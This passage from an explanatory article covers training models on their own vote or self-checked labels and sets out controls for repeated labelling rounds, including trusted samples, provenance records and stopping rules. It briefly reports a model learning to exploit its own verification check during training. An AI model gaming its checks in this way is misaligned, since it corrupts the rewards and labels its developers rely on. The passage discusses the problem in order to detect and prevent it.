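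An outside check on the labels can break this loop. He and colleagues tested this with a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic, so they let the model check its own solutions. About 200 steps into training, its verdicts became less accurate as it learned to exploit the check, but they then recovered, while the true accuracy of its solutions kept rising. A program that runs code or verifies proofs is even safer because it doesn't change when the model does. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to voting by checking answers with an outside tool and giving verified ones more weight.

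Gains can also last through repeated passes over the same problems. Zuo and colleagues trained their models on the AIME problems for 80 passes, with a new vote on the answers in each pass. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of their problems, the model kept improving through three passes and did nearly as well as when trained on all the problems with true answers. They could choose these problems without an answer key by picking the ones on which the model's answers agreed most.

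As with training on debate labels, some of the largest gains probably come from ability that the model already had. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned version of that model, which its developers had trained to answer questions, scored 73.2% before vote training and 77.9% afterwards. The two teams sampled answers slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that ordinary instruction training could have produced most of the first model's gain.

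Complete collapse is therefore avoidable, and reading a few labels is enough to see that they are all the same. The bigger danger for a labelling project is harder to notice. As in the example with misleading items, the average can improve while a shared mistake becomes unanimous. Mixing in old data does little to correct the mistake if the old labels also contain it, and few labelling tasks can be checked as reliably as arithmetic.

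### Controls over repeated rounds

The simplest control is to avoid relabelling. When Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model label all the problems once and kept the labels fixed, training was much more stable and the results were about as good. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar benefit from separating the reward from the model being trained. A project should therefore have a reason for each new round of labelling, such as new kinds of items or a clearly better labeller.

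If it does continue, each of these controls watches for a different sign of trouble.

| Control | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed trusted sample that no model trains on | Accuracy falls, overall or on one label, while agreement rises | Problems with kinds of items that appeared after the project drew the sample |
| A record of where each label came from | Confirmed errors trace back to the same model, prompt or round | Errors that every labeller makes |
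| A labeller from another model family | It disagrees with the student more often than in the last round | Mistakes that both families share |
| Human-labelled data kept in every training set | The student contradicts more of the human labels, or uses a rare label less often than people did | Mistakes in the human labels |
| A stopping rule, written before the first round | Accuracy on the trusted sample drops by a set amount | A decline too slow or too narrow to trigger the rule |

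The trusted sample is the most important of these because only it directly measures whether the labels are right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that several kinds of failure can go unnoticed while the internal reward rises, and argues for keeping evidence independent of the training loop.

Using the same trusted items each time also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose a labeller gets 434 of 457 items right in one round and its successor gets 420, a fall from 95% to 92%. If the two rounds used separate samples, the 3.1-point difference would be just within the margin of error. With the same items, the project can look only at those whose result changed. If 20 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about one time in a hundred. The misleading items need a separate count because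 accuracy on them can fall while the overall average rises.

The record for each label should include the exact version of the model that produced it, the round, and the labels that model was trained on. Then, if a round turns out badly, the project can remove its labels and everything that later models learned from them. The record should also name the model's base model, because two models sold under different names may share one, which would make either a poor independent check on the other. Human labels should be recorded too, because some annotators secretly use chatbots.

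It helps to track how often each label appears, starting with the human-labelled data. If people marked 2% of comments as toxic and successive student models mark 1.5%, 0.9% and 0.4%, either the comments have changed or the students are getting worse at recognising toxic ones. Having people label a few hundred of the newest comments, plus extra ones that the student scores as borderline, would show which.

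A stopping rule needs few labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of their problems, about 174, were enough to identify a point close to the best result on every other test. In their experiment, collapse also coincided with sudden jumps in agreement and in how much the model's behaviour differed from the original model's. A project can monitor both without labels and check the trusted sample early if either jumps. If accuracy has fallen, the project should return to the best earlier model rather than try to repair the damage with another round. The final score should again come from a second trusted sample that was not used to choose the model.
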